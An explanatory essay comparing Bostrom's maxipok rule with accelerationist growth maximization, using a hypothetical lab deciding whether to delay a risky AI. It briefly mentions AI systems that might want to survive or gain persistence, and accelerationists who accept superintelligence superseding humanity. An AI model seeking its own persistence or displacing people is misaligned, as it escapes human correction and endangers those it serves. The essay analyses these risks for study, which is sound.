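# Maxipok and growth maximization: how two decision rules weigh a vast future against the risk of advanced AI

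## What do the two rules say, and what do they have in common?

Maxipok and growth maximization are two rules for deciding how fast humanity should develop powerful technology, and how much danger it should accept to get advanced artificial intelligence soon. Maxipok, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is short for "maximize the probability of an OK outcome". A future counts as OK if no existential catastrophe happens in it. An existential catastrophe is an event that ends Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically destroys its potential for desirable development. Growth maximization means choosing whatever makes technology, the economy or energy use grow fastest. It is a reconstruction of what accelerationists recommend, above all those in effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began online in 2022. Both camps appeal to the same prospect of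 a civilization descended from ours that uses the resources of many star systems over billions of years. The cosmic stakes are the value that such a civilization could realize.

The two rules recommend different choices in a case like this one. A laboratory has finished an AI system that could speed up all further progress, from medicine to spaceflight, but that also has some chance of ending civilization, say 5%. If its builders hold it back and work on it for another ten years, they can lower that chance to 1%. During the delay, people would die of diseases that the system might have cured, and any settlement of other stars would start ten years later.

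Someone who follows maxipok waits the ten years, unless other dangers would add more risk in that time than the extra work removes. The yearly chance of existential catastrophe from causes other than the AI, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, is called the background risk. Someone who follows growth maximization, at least on its plainest reading, deploys at once, because waiting would mean ten years of slower growth. The two people differ in what they count as lost with each year of delay, so they also differ in risk tolerance, the highest probability of catastrophe at which they would still deploy now.

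The two camps disagree to a large extent about how dangerous AI is. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, the critic Émile Torres describes them as closely related and says their most significant difference lies in their estimates of existential risk, which accelerationists put at very low or zero. But the example fixes the risk at 5% for everyone, and the two rules still lead to opposite decisions, so even if their supporters want the same future, the rules must differ in something other than the estimate of danger.

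### Maxipok and its terms

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, introduced maxipok as a rule of thumb for people acting "out of concern for humankind as a whole", and wrote that there are clearly other moral objectives than preventing a terminal global disaster. The newer wording in *Beyond Existential Risk*, from the research organisation Forethought, also limits the rule to someone "pursuing the impartial good".

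Existential catastrophe covers more than extinction. Bostrom sorted the possibilities into four groups. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a sudden disaster. In a "crunch", humans survive but can never develop any further. In a "shriek", an advanced civilization arises but realizes only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilization arises but drifts irrevocably towards losing nearly everything we value. The loss is permanent in all four. Bostrom doesn't count a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, because although it would be horrible, humanity could eventually recover.

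Under this definition, a permanent halt to technological progress is itself an existential catastrophe (Bostrom classes it as a "crunch"), so stopping progress for good cannot satisfy maxipok. The definition also refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which can include successors who are not biologically human. Whether a world of machines counts as an OK outcome therefore depends on what happens to the potential of intelligent life there.

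The probability in the rule is subjective, meaning the best estimate people can make with what they know. Bostrom's example is the first atomic bomb test, which some physicists had worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but on his account the test still carried an existential risk at the time, because the people deciding could not yet rule it out.

Maxipok counts any future without an existential catastrophe as OK, and it does not rank a magnificent future above a merely tolerable one. Bostrom therefore calls it "a kind of satisficing rule", where satisficing means aiming for good enough. He also distinguishes maxipok, which compares actions by how likely they make an existential catastrophe, from maximin, which picks the action whose worst possible result is least bad. No action removes every existential risk, so the worst case is always an existential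 catastrophe, and a follower of maximin would choose whatever is most enjoyable on the assumption that the end is near.

Behind both maxipok and the arguments over it stands expected value, the usual way of comparing options whose results are uncertain. One multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products. Take two rescue plans:

- Plan A saves 100 people for certain: 1 × 100 = 100.
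- Plan B saves 1,000 people with probability 0.2 and otherwise nobody: 0.2 × 1,000 = 200.

Plan B has the higher expected value even though it fails four times out of five. The size of the cosmic stakes matters so much because a small change in the probability of a very large value can outweigh almost anything else in the sum.

### How large are the stakes?

The best-known estimate comes from Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*. He asked how many human lives the stars in our region of the universe could support if an advanced civilization turned their energy into computing power and ran simulated human minds on it. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies to which the Milky Way belongs, and used three inputs:

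- 10¹³ stars in the supercluster
- 10⁴² computer operations per second from the resources of each star
- 10¹⁷ operations per second to match one human brain

Multiplying the first two figures gives 10⁵⁵ operations per second for the whole supercluster. Dividing that by 10¹⁷ gives 10³⁸ minds running at any one time. If a life lasts roughly a century, then about 10³⁸ potential lives are lost for each century in which nobody has colonized the supercluster. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so the loss per second is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

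He then made a more cautious estimate that left out simulated minds. He assumed that an average star could sustain 10¹⁰ biological humans, somewhat more than the Earth's present population. The supercluster could then hold 10²³ people, and every second of delay would lose more than 10¹³ (ten trillion) potential lives.

Some of these inputs are much less reliable than others. Bostrom gives the number of stars only as a rough approximation. The figure of 10⁴² operations per second comes from an unpublished 2002 manuscript by R. J. Bradbury on "Matrioshka brains", hypothetical computers built around a star to run on its whole output. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) explains the figure as 10²⁶ watts of starlight divided by 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation.

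The energy per operation is plausible if an "operation" is the switching of a single logic gate, which Gurses puts at about 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules for a high-performance gate in 2023. A full arithmetic operation uses far more. Gurses's data for the supercomputer El Capitan imply about 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, roughly 160,000 times Bradbury's allowance. With present-day hardware, the estimate could therefore fall by about five orders of magnitude, depending on what counts as an operation, which would still leave about 10³³ lives per century. The engineering is more speculative, since the estimate assumes 10¹³ computers that each use the whole output of a star, and nobody has built anything remotely like one.

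The figure for the brain is also uncertain, though Bostrom writes "or less", and a lower figure would allow more minds. It is harder to know whether a simulated brain would have experiences at all. The EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* states the assumption that consciousness, and whatever else matters morally about a brain, depends on how the brain is organized and not on what it is made of. If that is false, the 10³⁸ simulated lives have no moral value and only the biological estimate remains. That estimate is uncertain too, because Bostrom assumes ten billion people per star without deriving the number.

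He did not want the argument to depend on any particular exponent, and wrote that what mattered for his purposes was that the numbers are huge. He set aside a much larger estimate of at least 10⁴⁶ lives per century, which Milan Ćirković had derived from the rate at which entropy increases, because it assumed that a civilization could use all the lost entropy, and no known technology comes close to doing so.

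The term "astronomical waste" is used in two senses. In Bostrom's title it refers to the loss from *delayed* expansion, but as the EA Forum entry points out, many writers use it for the loss when expansion *fails*, for instance because humanity has gone extinct. On Bostrom's main estimate, 10³⁸ lives are lost if expansion is delayed by a century. A billion years contain ten million centuries, so if a supercluster were never settled, 10⁴⁵ lives would be lost over the first billion years alone. Bostrom's argument that safety outweighs speed starts from this difference.

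### Which people count?

All these figures count people who may never exist. Counting their absence as a loss requires the impersonal view, which holds that possible future people matter even if our choices decide whether they come to exist. On this view, an empty galaxy is worse than one full of happy lives, even though the empty one has nobody in it to regret this.

On a person-affecting view, our choices matter only for their effects on people who exist now or will exist anyway, so the missing 10³⁸ lives are no loss to anyone. Extinction would still be terrible because it would cut short the lives of people already here. Bostrom assumed an average loss of 40 years for each of the roughly six billion people alive when he wrote, or 240 billion years of life in total. This would be an enormous disaster, but one on a human scale, and he compared it with the toll of poverty, hunger and disease.

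The qualification "will exist anyway" excludes nearly everyone in the distant future. Bostrom notes that any choice with a large effect on the future also changes who meets whom and which children are conceived. After a while, hardly anyone alive would also have been born if we had chosen differently. A person-affecting view therefore gives most of its weight to the present generation, for whom it matters whether new medicine arrives in ten years or in fifty.

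### The Kardashev scale

Accelerationists tend to describe the same future in terms of energy, which they measure on the Kardashev scale. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed the scale in 1964 while estimating how much power an extraterrestrial civilization might use for radio transmission. In the version common today, a Type I civilization can use the energy of a planet, Type II that of a star and Type III that of a galaxy. Gurses points out that the planetary definition of Type I came later. Kardashev's original Type I was a civilization at about Earth's level at the time, using 4 × 10¹² watts.

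Astronomers have since turned the three types into a continuous index. With *P* for the power a civilization uses, in watts, the index is

K = (log₁₀ *P* − 6) / 10

which puts Type I at 10¹⁶ watts, Type II at 10²⁶ and Type III at 10³⁶. Each whole step is a ten-billionfold increase. Humanity used an average of 1.9 × 10¹³ watts in 2025, so it stands at K = 0.73. A projection in *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) carries the growth rate since 1975 forward and has humanity reaching Type I around the year 2500, with anything beyond that more speculative.

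Bostrom's future scores K = 3.3 on the same index, since his 10¹³ stars, at Bradbury's 10²⁶ watts each, supply 10³⁹ watts. He and the accelerationist therefore envision civilizations of much the same size, but he counts lives and the accelerationist counts watts. The scale includes every watt regardless of its use, so two civilizations with the same K could differ completely in how many people they contain and how well those people live.

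### The two camps

Maxipok's supporters are mainly philosophers and researchers who study existential risk. Many are close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. Many are also longtermists, who hold that the effects of our actions on the distant future matter a great deal, or even most of all. They judge a new technology by whether it raises or lowers the chance that civilization survives, and they are not generally opposed to technology. In the paper that introduced maxipok, Bostrom argued for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He counted superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) among the technologies especially worth promoting, since having it early would help against other risks.

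The accelerationist camp is younger and looser. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who formerly worked on quantum computing at Google, became its best-known voice under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. Investors such as Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, took up the e/acc label, and Andreessen published a manifesto in 2023. According to Fortune (2023), he wrote there that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives". That argument concerns people alive today, and one can accept it without caring about other galaxies. Verdon's circle thinks further ahead, to a civilization that leaves the solar system in search of more energy.

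Bostrom stated maxipok in a sentence, explained its purpose and acknowledged its limits. Accelerationists have published nothing as definite for growth maximization. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, one of the movement's founding texts, is a self-described set of "quickly put together point-form notes" and contains no decision rule. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* observes that e/acc has a clearer idea of what it opposes, including AI safety and effective altruism, than of what it supports.

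Growth maximization is an attempt to state a rule that would make sense of accelerationists' recommendations, and some accelerationists might reject it. Technology, the economy and energy use often grow together, but the rule does not settle which should take priority when they conflict. It also does not specify the period over which growth should be as fast as possible. In the laboratory's case, the period could determine which option the rule recommends. The option that gives the fastest growth over the next ten years may not give the most growth over the next billion, because it could end civilization.

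## Why does a vast future lead Bostrom to put safety before speed?

The first half of *Astronomical Waste* reads like an accelerationist text. Bostrom opens by describing energy that stars radiate into empty space or that disappears into black holes, which an advanced civilization could have used to support worthwhile lives. He then estimates how many potential lives are lost with each second of delay. Bostrom argues that a utilitarian, who judges actions by how much they add to total well-being, should not respond by hurrying, even though that seems the obvious answer. His reasons are the main argument for following maxipok.

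### The apparent case for speed

Suppose an engineer's work brings forward the settlement of the Virgo Supercluster by one second. On Bostrom's main estimate, this would add about 10²⁹ lives to the history of the universe. His cautious estimate, which counts only biological humans, is more than 10¹³. No charity that treats disease or relieves poverty could match either figure, because only about eight billion people are alive to be helped. Speeding up technology, or the economic growth that supports it, therefore seems to do more good than practically anything else.

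Many people who are not utilitarians would have to agree. Bostrom allows that a good life might consist of friendship, noble character or the appreciation of beauty as well as pleasure. His argument requires the lives to be worth living, which he considers a weak assumption because most people think that even present lives usually are. It also requires that a good life count for no less when many other people are happy too or when it takes place later.

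Bostrom thinks both conditions can be relaxed. If diversity is part of what matters, for example, each additional billion people may add less value than the billion before, but the total still becomes enormous as long as some significant part of the value keeps adding up. He also says the conclusion would still hold with some discounting of future goods. Allowing for discounting causes more problems once the comparison includes risk.

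### Why catastrophe outweighs delay

A civilization that starts expanding late loses only the first years of its expansion, whereas an existential catastrophe takes away all of them. Bostrom points out that galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays people could realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades.

A short derivation gives the point at which the two losses are equal. Suppose that a settled supercluster would realize value at a steady rate of *v* per year, and that its resources stay usable for *T* years from now, whether or not anyone has arrived to use them. A civilization that starts at once realizes *vT* in total. One that starts *d* years late loses *vd*, which is a fraction *d*/*T* of the whole. If the delay also lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by Δ*p*, the expected gain is Δ*p* × *vT*. To a close approximation, waiting breaks even when

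Δ*p* × *vT* = *vd*, and therefore *d* = Δ*p* × *T*

If *T* is one billion years and Δ*p* is one percentage point, *d* is 10 million years. Bostrom gives the figure as "over 10 million years" without showing the derivation, but a usable future of somewhat more than a billion years produces his result.

The rate *v* includes everything that made the estimates of lost lives so large: the number of stars, the computers around them and the minds those computers could run. It appears on both sides of the equation and cancels. The table shows the effect for the laboratory that can lower its AI's risk from 5% to 1% by waiting ten years, assuming a usable future of one billion years.

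| | Counting simulated minds | Counting biological humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Potential lives per century | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost through a ten-year delay | 10³⁷ | 10²² |
| Expected lives gained through lower risk | 4 × 10⁴³ | 4 × 10²⁸ |
| Gain divided by loss | 4 million | 4 million |

The values in the two columns differ by a factor of 10¹⁵, but the ratio in the last row is the same in both. Someone who doubts that simulated minds have experiences can therefore still accept the argument for safety over speed. In this example, a ten-year delay loses one part in 100 million of the future, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than a millionth of a percentage point.

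The size of *v* matters when the benefits of speed go to people alive today. About 60 million people die each year, so an AI that prevented every death would save about 600 million lives over the ten years. The expected gain from waiting exceeds this even on the biological estimate, but only because that estimate is so large.

The delay that a given reduction in risk can justify depends on the length of the future, *T*. If *T* were a million years, a reduction of one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 10,000 years, and if *T* were a thousand years, only ten. For the laboratory, though, waiting is the better choice even if the usable future is far shorter than a billion years. With the risk that remains after the delay included, the threshold is about 250 years.

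Discounting has the same effect as a shorter future. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a ten-year delay removes almost a tenth of the value of everything that comes afterwards, which is more than the four percentage points of safety would add. The laboratory should then deploy at once, as it should at any rate above about 0.4%. Bostrom's concession that some discounting does no harm therefore holds when he argues that delay loses a lot of value in absolute terms, but it is much less secure when he compares delay with risk. He notes that utilitarians commonly reject discounting for moral goods.

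The derivation also assumes that any future without an existential catastrophe is worth roughly the full *vT*. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* calls this assumption Dichotomy and says that maxipok depends heavily on it.

### The galaxies that move out of reach

The usable future of one billion years is a round number, but it can be checked against cosmology. The universe's expansion is accelerating, so distant galaxies continually pass permanently out of reach of anything sent from Earth. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculated how quickly this happens.

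Ord calls the region we could still influence the "affectable universe". It is a sphere around the Earth with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, measured in a way that factors out the expansion of space. The radius shrinks by about one light year each year. Because a sphere's volume depends on the cube of its radius, the volume shrinks three times as fast in proportion, by about 3 parts in 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion, each year. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion. About three of the region's 20 billion galaxies become unreachable every year.

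At this rate it takes 50 million years to lose 1% of the volume. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would thus justify a delay of 50 million years, five times as long as the calculation with *T* at one billion years allowed. That calculation counts lost years of use and this one counts lost places to settle, but a delay of a few decades is negligible by comparison with either result. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) rejected the idea that the receding galaxies call for "a grand strategy of haste", because what matters is the relative loss. In the later paper he added that a year's delay would also make up for the loss if it made spacecraft faster, or improved what people eventually did in each galaxy, by one part in 5 billion.

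Ord estimates that a longer delay of a billion years would put about 20% of the reachable galaxies out of range, and a delay of ten billion years about 80%. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would remain within reach.

Ord finds that the proportion lost with each year of delay is very similar for any spacecraft speed above 2% of the speed of light. This holds even though spacecraft with a top speed of a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter as those moving at nearly the speed of light. The affectable universe also contains at least 100 million times as many stars as Bostrom's supercluster, which makes the stakes larger without making delay any worse relative to catastrophe. Bostrom had reason to stop at the supercluster, because the larger the region, the less certain it is that no other civilization will have settled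 parts of it first.

Bostrom opened his paper with another loss, the starlight that already goes unused, which may matter even less than the loss of receding galaxies. According to Ord, stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter falling towards a black hole turns 5.7% of its mass into light. If a civilization could use that process or a similar one, the starlight wasted before it arrived would be insignificant. Ord acknowledges the engineering obstacles, and nobody knows whether a civilization could overcome them.

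All these figures are based on the standard cosmological model, in which the dark energy that drives the expansion has a constant density. If the density grew over time, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, and a civilization would have much less time. If dark energy weakened enough, the number of reachable galaxies might be unlimited, and delay would lose less. Ord wrote in 2021 that the best measurements were consistent with the standard model but could not yet rule out the alternatives.

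### If only existing people count

The break-even calculation depends on the impersonal view, because nearly all the lives it includes belong to people who may never exist. In the last part of *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom considers a utilitarian with a person-affecting view and reaches a less definite conclusion.

If nobody alive today will live to benefit from space settlement, such a utilitarian should regard existential risk as very important but not overriding. But Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of surviving that long below about 1%, given how often technological forecasts have failed. Researchers might find a way to halt ageing within our lifetimes, and some people alive today might then live for what felt like billions of years.

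It is uncertain how much extra resources would benefit existing people. Bostrom observes that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of modest means, so extra resources may soon stop improving a life. But he suggests that advanced technology might convert resources into greater mental capacities and longer lives, which might not lose their value in the same way. If so, existing people have an astronomical amount to gain, which they could lose through an existential catastrophe or by dying of old age before the technology arrives. A total utilitarian, who adds up the well-being of everyone who ever lives, should always choose safety when it conflicts with speed. On the person-affecting view, the two must be balanced. Bostrom returned to this problem in a 2026 paper on existing people.

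The same problem affects the definition of an OK outcome. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom noted that many people would consider a future desirable only if it included as many as possible of those now alive. By that standard, even if advanced technology arrived smoothly eighty years from now, the result could count as an existential disaster, because almost everyone alive today would have died by then. He called this a "profound axiological problem" (one about what is valuable) and did not try to resolve it.

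### From the argument to a rule of thumb

Bostrom proposed maxipok in 2002, slightly before the break-even argument that now supports it. He relied then on the enormous harm of an existential disaster and his judgement that one was fairly likely. He thought it would be misguided to put the probability below 25%, though he called this a subjective opinion and added that even 1% would deserve serious attention. He also meant the rule to counter people's tendency to spend their moral effort on projects that feel good, since working on risks that do not yet make any living creature suffer gives little of that satisfaction.

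A year later, *Astronomical Waste* compared existential risk with delay. In it, Bostrom condensed the utilitarian's duty into the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" and made this "priority number one, two, three and four". Forethought says this argument applies to "risk-neutral totalist utilitarians". These are total utilitarians who judge options by expected value, so they don't prefer a safe result to a gamble with the same average.

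Bostrom restated maxipok in 2013, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He kept nearly the same wording but replaced "existential disaster" with "existential catastrophe". Forethought summarizes his later position as the view that existential risk should be the dominant consideration whenever we act out of impersonal concern.

The break-even formula helps explain why maxipok is only a rule of thumb. Maxipok considers the change in risk, Δ*p*, but ignores the length of the delay, while a full calculation of expected value includes both. The two methods almost always give the same answer for delays of a few decades, but they can give different answers in extreme cases. Suppose that waiting a million years would lower the risk by one part in 100,000. Someone who applied maxipok literally would wait, but with a usable future of a billion years, that much safety is worth a delay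 of only 10,000 years.

Such cases barely weaken a rule for decisions people actually face. A commenter on the EA Forum's post of *Against Maxipok* objected to calling maxipok "false", since no heuristic gives the right answer every time. The commenter argued that the fair test is how often it gives good answers compared with other heuristics people might have used.

Maxipok does better than maximin on that test. In the laboratory's case, the worst possible result is the end of civilization whether the risk is 5% or 1%, so ten years of safety work would have no value under maximin.

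### Why a permanent ban also fails

Bostrom's 2013 paper replaced his four earlier classes of existential catastrophe with more descriptive ones:

- **Human extinction** means that humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity, the stage at which it has nearly all the productive power and control over nature that are feasible.
- **Permanent stagnation** means that humanity survives but never reaches that stage.
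- **Flawed realization** means that humanity reaches it in a way that is dismally and irreparably flawed.
- **Subsequent ruination** means that humanity reaches it with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

Permanent stagnation largely corresponds to what Bostrom called a "crunch" in 2002. He imagined that survivors of a collapse might never rebuild an industrial society because earlier generations had used up the easily accessible coal, oil and minerals. He also imagined that a religious or ecological movement might take control of the world and use surveillance to make its rule permanent. Stagnation doesn't strictly require a world government, since progress has stood still in many places for long periods without one. Bostrom considered all of this much less likely than sudden extinction, but wrote that it would deserve a closer look if technological development slowed substantially.

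A permanent ban on advanced technology would enforce stagnation by law, and Bostrom says that without technology, our chance of avoiding existential risks would be nil. A temporary ban is acceptable, but any chance that it becomes permanent counts in full as existential risk. The laboratory's ten-year delay raises the probability of an OK outcome from 95% to 99%. If there were a 4% chance that the delay would become a permanent ban, almost the whole gain would disappear, and at 5%, deploying at once would be safer.

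### When waiting does not lower the risk

The case for patience assumes that waiting lowers the *total* risk of existential catastrophe. If it doesn't, maxipok gives no reason to wait, even if little would be lost by waiting.

Background risk is one possible reason to deploy immediately. Suppose the laboratory's AI, if it worked safely, would end every other existential danger as soon as it was deployed. Waiting ten years would then mean ten more years of exposure to dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Deploying now gives a 95% chance of an OK outcome, while waiting gives 99% multiplied by the chance of surviving the ten years. The two are equal when the background risk is about 0.4% a year, and above that level maxipok favours immediate deployment. But if the AI would leave the other dangers unchanged, they threaten civilization equally in both cases and don't affect the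 comparison.

In 2013, Bostrom compared humanity to a rocket in mid-air to show that slowing down can itself be dangerous. A rocket is stable on the launch pad and in space, but not in between. If it cuts its fuel use until it only just hovers, it stays up longer and then crashes. It may do better to burn fuel faster until it escapes the Earth's gravity.

Other developers can also defeat the purpose of waiting by going ahead. Bostrom asked in 2002 how much safety the world would gain if most countries outlawed a destructive technology but a few less scrupulous ones developed it anyway. In the most extreme case, where the spread of a technology would very probably lead to an existential catastrophe and persuasion had failed, he thought other states would be justified in using force against a country that refused to accept controls. Whether waiting lowers the risk may therefore depend on enforcement,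 which can create its own dangers.

### Choosing the order of technologies

Bostrom doubted that governments could permanently stop any feasible technology with large commercial potential, but he thought they could influence how fast different technologies develop and in what order. He therefore advised slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, an approach he called "differential technological development".

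In biology, this policy would favour vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective equipment and sensors, while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, Bostrom worried about microscopic machines that could copy themselves and consume the living world, so defences should be ready before many groups have the means to attack. He also saw a strong initial case for developing information technology, surveillance and ways of enhancing human intelligence "as vigorously as possible", since these could help against many risks. Someone who follows maxipok may therefore support very rapid growth in one field and a halt in another.

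Superintelligence is hard to place in this scheme because it is both a danger and a possible protection. In 2002 Bostrom argued for having it early because we would have to face its dangers eventually, and because it could shorten the period between the first dangerous nanomachines and adequate defences against them. Having nanotechnology first, by contrast, would do little to make superintelligence safer. This argument shows that we cannot avoid the danger forever, but delay could still reduce it. In the laboratory's case, ten years of work reduce it considerably.

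Whether someone following maxipok would wait or deploy now can depend on the order of events. Suppose that self-copying nanomachines carry a 10% risk of existential catastrophe if humanity faces them alone, but only 2% if a safe superintelligence is there to help. If they arrive during the ten years of waiting, the probability of an OK outcome is 0.90 × 0.99, or about 89%, compared with 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93%, if the laboratory deploys now. Someone following maxipok would therefore deploy now. If the nanomachines arrive after the ten years, waiting gives 0.99 × 0.98, or about 97%, so the same person would wait.

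## Why does a vast future lead accelerationists to put speed first?

Accelerationists look forward to the same enormous future as Bostrom, but they rarely weigh the losses from delay against the losses from a catastrophe. They give three reasons for accepting the dangers of rapid progress: that growth is the goal itself, that open competition is more likely than central control to lead to good outcomes, and that the danger is small or invented. Someone can accept any of these and reject the others.

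### The argument from physics

In July 2022, Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, and a co-author known as bayeslord set out the movement's reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Their loosely ordered points amount to an argument with five premises. It depends on the idea of free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do useful work.

1. Matter tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture more free energy and use it up.
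2. Life is one of these forms, and intelligence helps living things find and capture more resources.
3. Companies and states are larger organisms of the same kind. Markets direct resources to the ones that are useful to civilization, so capitalism is also "a form of intelligence".
4. Most free energy lies beyond the Earth and the solar system, and minds will have to move to non-biological bodies to spread that far.
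5. People should follow this tendency, which the authors call the "will of the universe".

They conclude that people should help growth along and should not try to slow it.

Verdon and bayeslord support the first premise by citing the physicist Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation" and a theorem in statistical physics. According to the theorem, the likelihood that a process will reverse itself falls exponentially with the entropy it produces. Concluding from this that the universe "exponentially favors" whatever captures the most energy requires further assumptions. But the rest of the argument needs only the weaker claim that organisms and economies that captured more energy have usually outgrown the others.

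The fourth premise brings in the vast future. The Sun alone gives off about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses, so almost all physically possible growth would have to happen away from the Earth. But none of the premises includes the probability that growth destroys the civilization that is growing. Accelerationists do warn that trying to hold humanity in a "static equilibrium" would lead to "catastrophic failure". Bostrom agrees that permanent stagnation would be a catastrophe, but a laboratory that delays its AI by ten years to make it safer is not proposing permanent stagnation.

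### Is growth good because it is natural?

The first four premises describe how the world works, while the fifth is about what people should do. A description of what nature favours can't show that we ought to favour it too. One reader of the Notes made this objection with a story about a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer. The doctor says it is the "will of the universe" for her to die so that the nutrients in her body can feed younger living things. He may be right about the biology, but that isn't a reason to let her die.

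Verdon answered objections of this kind in a 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast Manifold. He said that suffering is not an objective quantity in physics, and that pleasure and pain are only rough signals of how likely an organism is to survive. In his view, people who pursue pleasure directly end up with slot machines and drugs. He considers the capture of free energy a better standard of progress because it can be measured. He compared critics who find this view insufficiently centred on humans to the people who attacked Galileo for moving the Earth out of the centre of the universe.

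However, being measurable does not make something valuable. A star releases far more energy than any civilization, but nobody thinks a galaxy full of stars is already a success. Hsu tried to exclude such cases by imagining alien visitors who look for processes that use a lot of energy and "do non-trivial things" with it. This fits Verdon's view better, since he counts energy only when it goes towards maintaining and expanding civilization. But physics has no measure of which uses of energy are non-trivial, so someone has to judge which ones matter, and Verdon hoped to avoid that kind of judgement.

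Verdon's other reply is the slogan "accelerate or die". He argues that people, companies and cultures that stop adapting disappear, while those that embrace technology pass on their genes and ideas. If he is right, anyone who wants to last has a practical reason to accelerate, but it doesn't follow that the survivors will be better than what they replace. Verdon also calls progress inevitable, which makes it puzzling that progress needs a movement to defend it. He seems to mean that somebody will eventually pursue it, and that people can still choose whether to join them or be left behind.

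In the same interview he described his goal as maximizing the "coherence time of civilization", or how long it lasts. That goal is much closer to Bostrom's than maximizing energy use is, because extinction would end the coherence time at once. Whether someone who values growth for itself should still accept a risk of extinction is a separate question.

### Why variance is supposed to help

The second reason for tolerating risk concerns how societies discover what works, and an accelerationist can defend it without relying on the physics. Verdon and bayeslord argue that governments have to use simple models to predict the effects of a new rule, but the economy is too complex and chaotic for such models to capture. More surveillance would not help, because officials would still have to simplify what they saw enough for a human to understand. Information also gets worse as it travels up a hierarchy,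 and if the people at the top become corrupt, nothing below them can correct the damage.

The alternative is to let many people try different things. The argument for this rests on a version of a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher: the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. The same logic applies to companies. If every company in an economy grows by 3% a year, average growth stays at 3%. If half the companies grow by 1% and half by 5%, the average also starts at 3%, but the faster companies gradually make up more of the economy. After 50 years they account for about 87% of it, and average growth has risen to 4.5%, without anyone having to know in advance which companies would do well.

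This is a good argument for allowing experiments whose failures stay small. If a start-up fails, its investors lose their money and everyone else carries on. Selection works differently when one failure can end the whole population. If each of 100 experiments has a 1% chance of destroying civilization, the chance of surviving all of them is only about 37%, no matter how good the best results are.

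Hsu suggested on Manifold that people worried about AI would happily accept variance as long as the risk of it going "very badly wrong for humans" was as low as possible. Verdon replied that "you can't make that trade". He said that the extreme results include the most valuable inventions, and that a society that suppresses extremes will become too rigid to cope with change.

He is right if nobody can tell the dangerous experiments from the useful ones beforehand, but sometimes people can. For example, governments confine the remaining smallpox virus to two laboratories while the rest of biology continues. The dangerous and useful uses of advanced AI are harder to separate, since a system that is good at designing medicines may also be good at designing poisons. How much useful variance a safety rule destroys therefore depends on how precisely it targets the danger.

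### Is the danger small or invented?

Only the third reason is fully compatible with maxipok. If deploying an AI carried almost no risk, someone following Bostrom's rule would have little to gain from waiting. An accelerationist who relies on this reason therefore has to show that the risk is in fact that low.

The Notes offer little evidence for it. Verdon and bayeslord expect conscious minds to have an evolutionary advantage over intelligent "zombies" that lack consciousness, so they tell "AGI alarmists" not to worry about zombies (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what human minds can). This addresses the fear that machines without consciousness will inherit the universe, but a conscious machine could also kill people. They also point out, correctly, that humans would never have existed if every earlier species had been afraid of its evolutionary offshoots,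 but those earlier species no longer exist.

Some accelerationists accept that the same could happen to us. In *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, Shapira says his opponent puts the chance that superintelligence will supersede humanity at 30% and is fine with it. Verdon and bayeslord likewise write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Anyone who thinks this way can assign a high probability to humans disappearing and a low one to catastrophe. On Bostrom's definition, though, more intelligence or greater energy use would not be enough to make such a future an OK outcome.

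Verdon's newer arguments concern how AI behaves. He said in the Hsu interview that people who worry about AI project human greed and suspicion onto machines that have "little to no interest in self-persistence". Today's systems start up, read some notes, do a piece of work and shut down. But he acknowledged that developers could build machines that want to survive, and elsewhere in the interview he described AIs as already gaining persistence. His reassurance therefore applies only to AI built without a drive to survive, and developers may build other kinds.

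He also thinks that fear can bring about what people are afraid of. Researchers who study the worst possible viruses may create one and let it escape, and activists who threaten to bomb data centres may give future machines a reason to treat humans as enemies. The virus example describes a real danger of some research. But it doesn't show that people become safer by thinking less about risks in general, since engineers build stronger bridges by studying how bridges collapse.

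### Andreessen and the lives AI could save

Andreessen (2023) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, relying far less on physics. He argues that technology is the only source of growth that can continue forever, and that "everything good is downstream of growth". He therefore values growth for what it does for people, and does not need to claim that it is good because it is natural. He shares the accelerationists' confidence in competition, and relies on Friedrich Hayek's argument that a central planner can never gather the knowledge spread among buyers and sellers. He also praises "embracing variance" and "leaps into the unknown". His closing list of "patron saints" begins with @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord.

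Andreessen argues that AI could prevent many common causes of death, including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. He calls the deaths that would result from slowing it down "a form of murder". He lists "existential risk" first among the names for what he calls a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology. He says that "all the machines work for us", but doesn't otherwise explain why an advanced AI would be safe.

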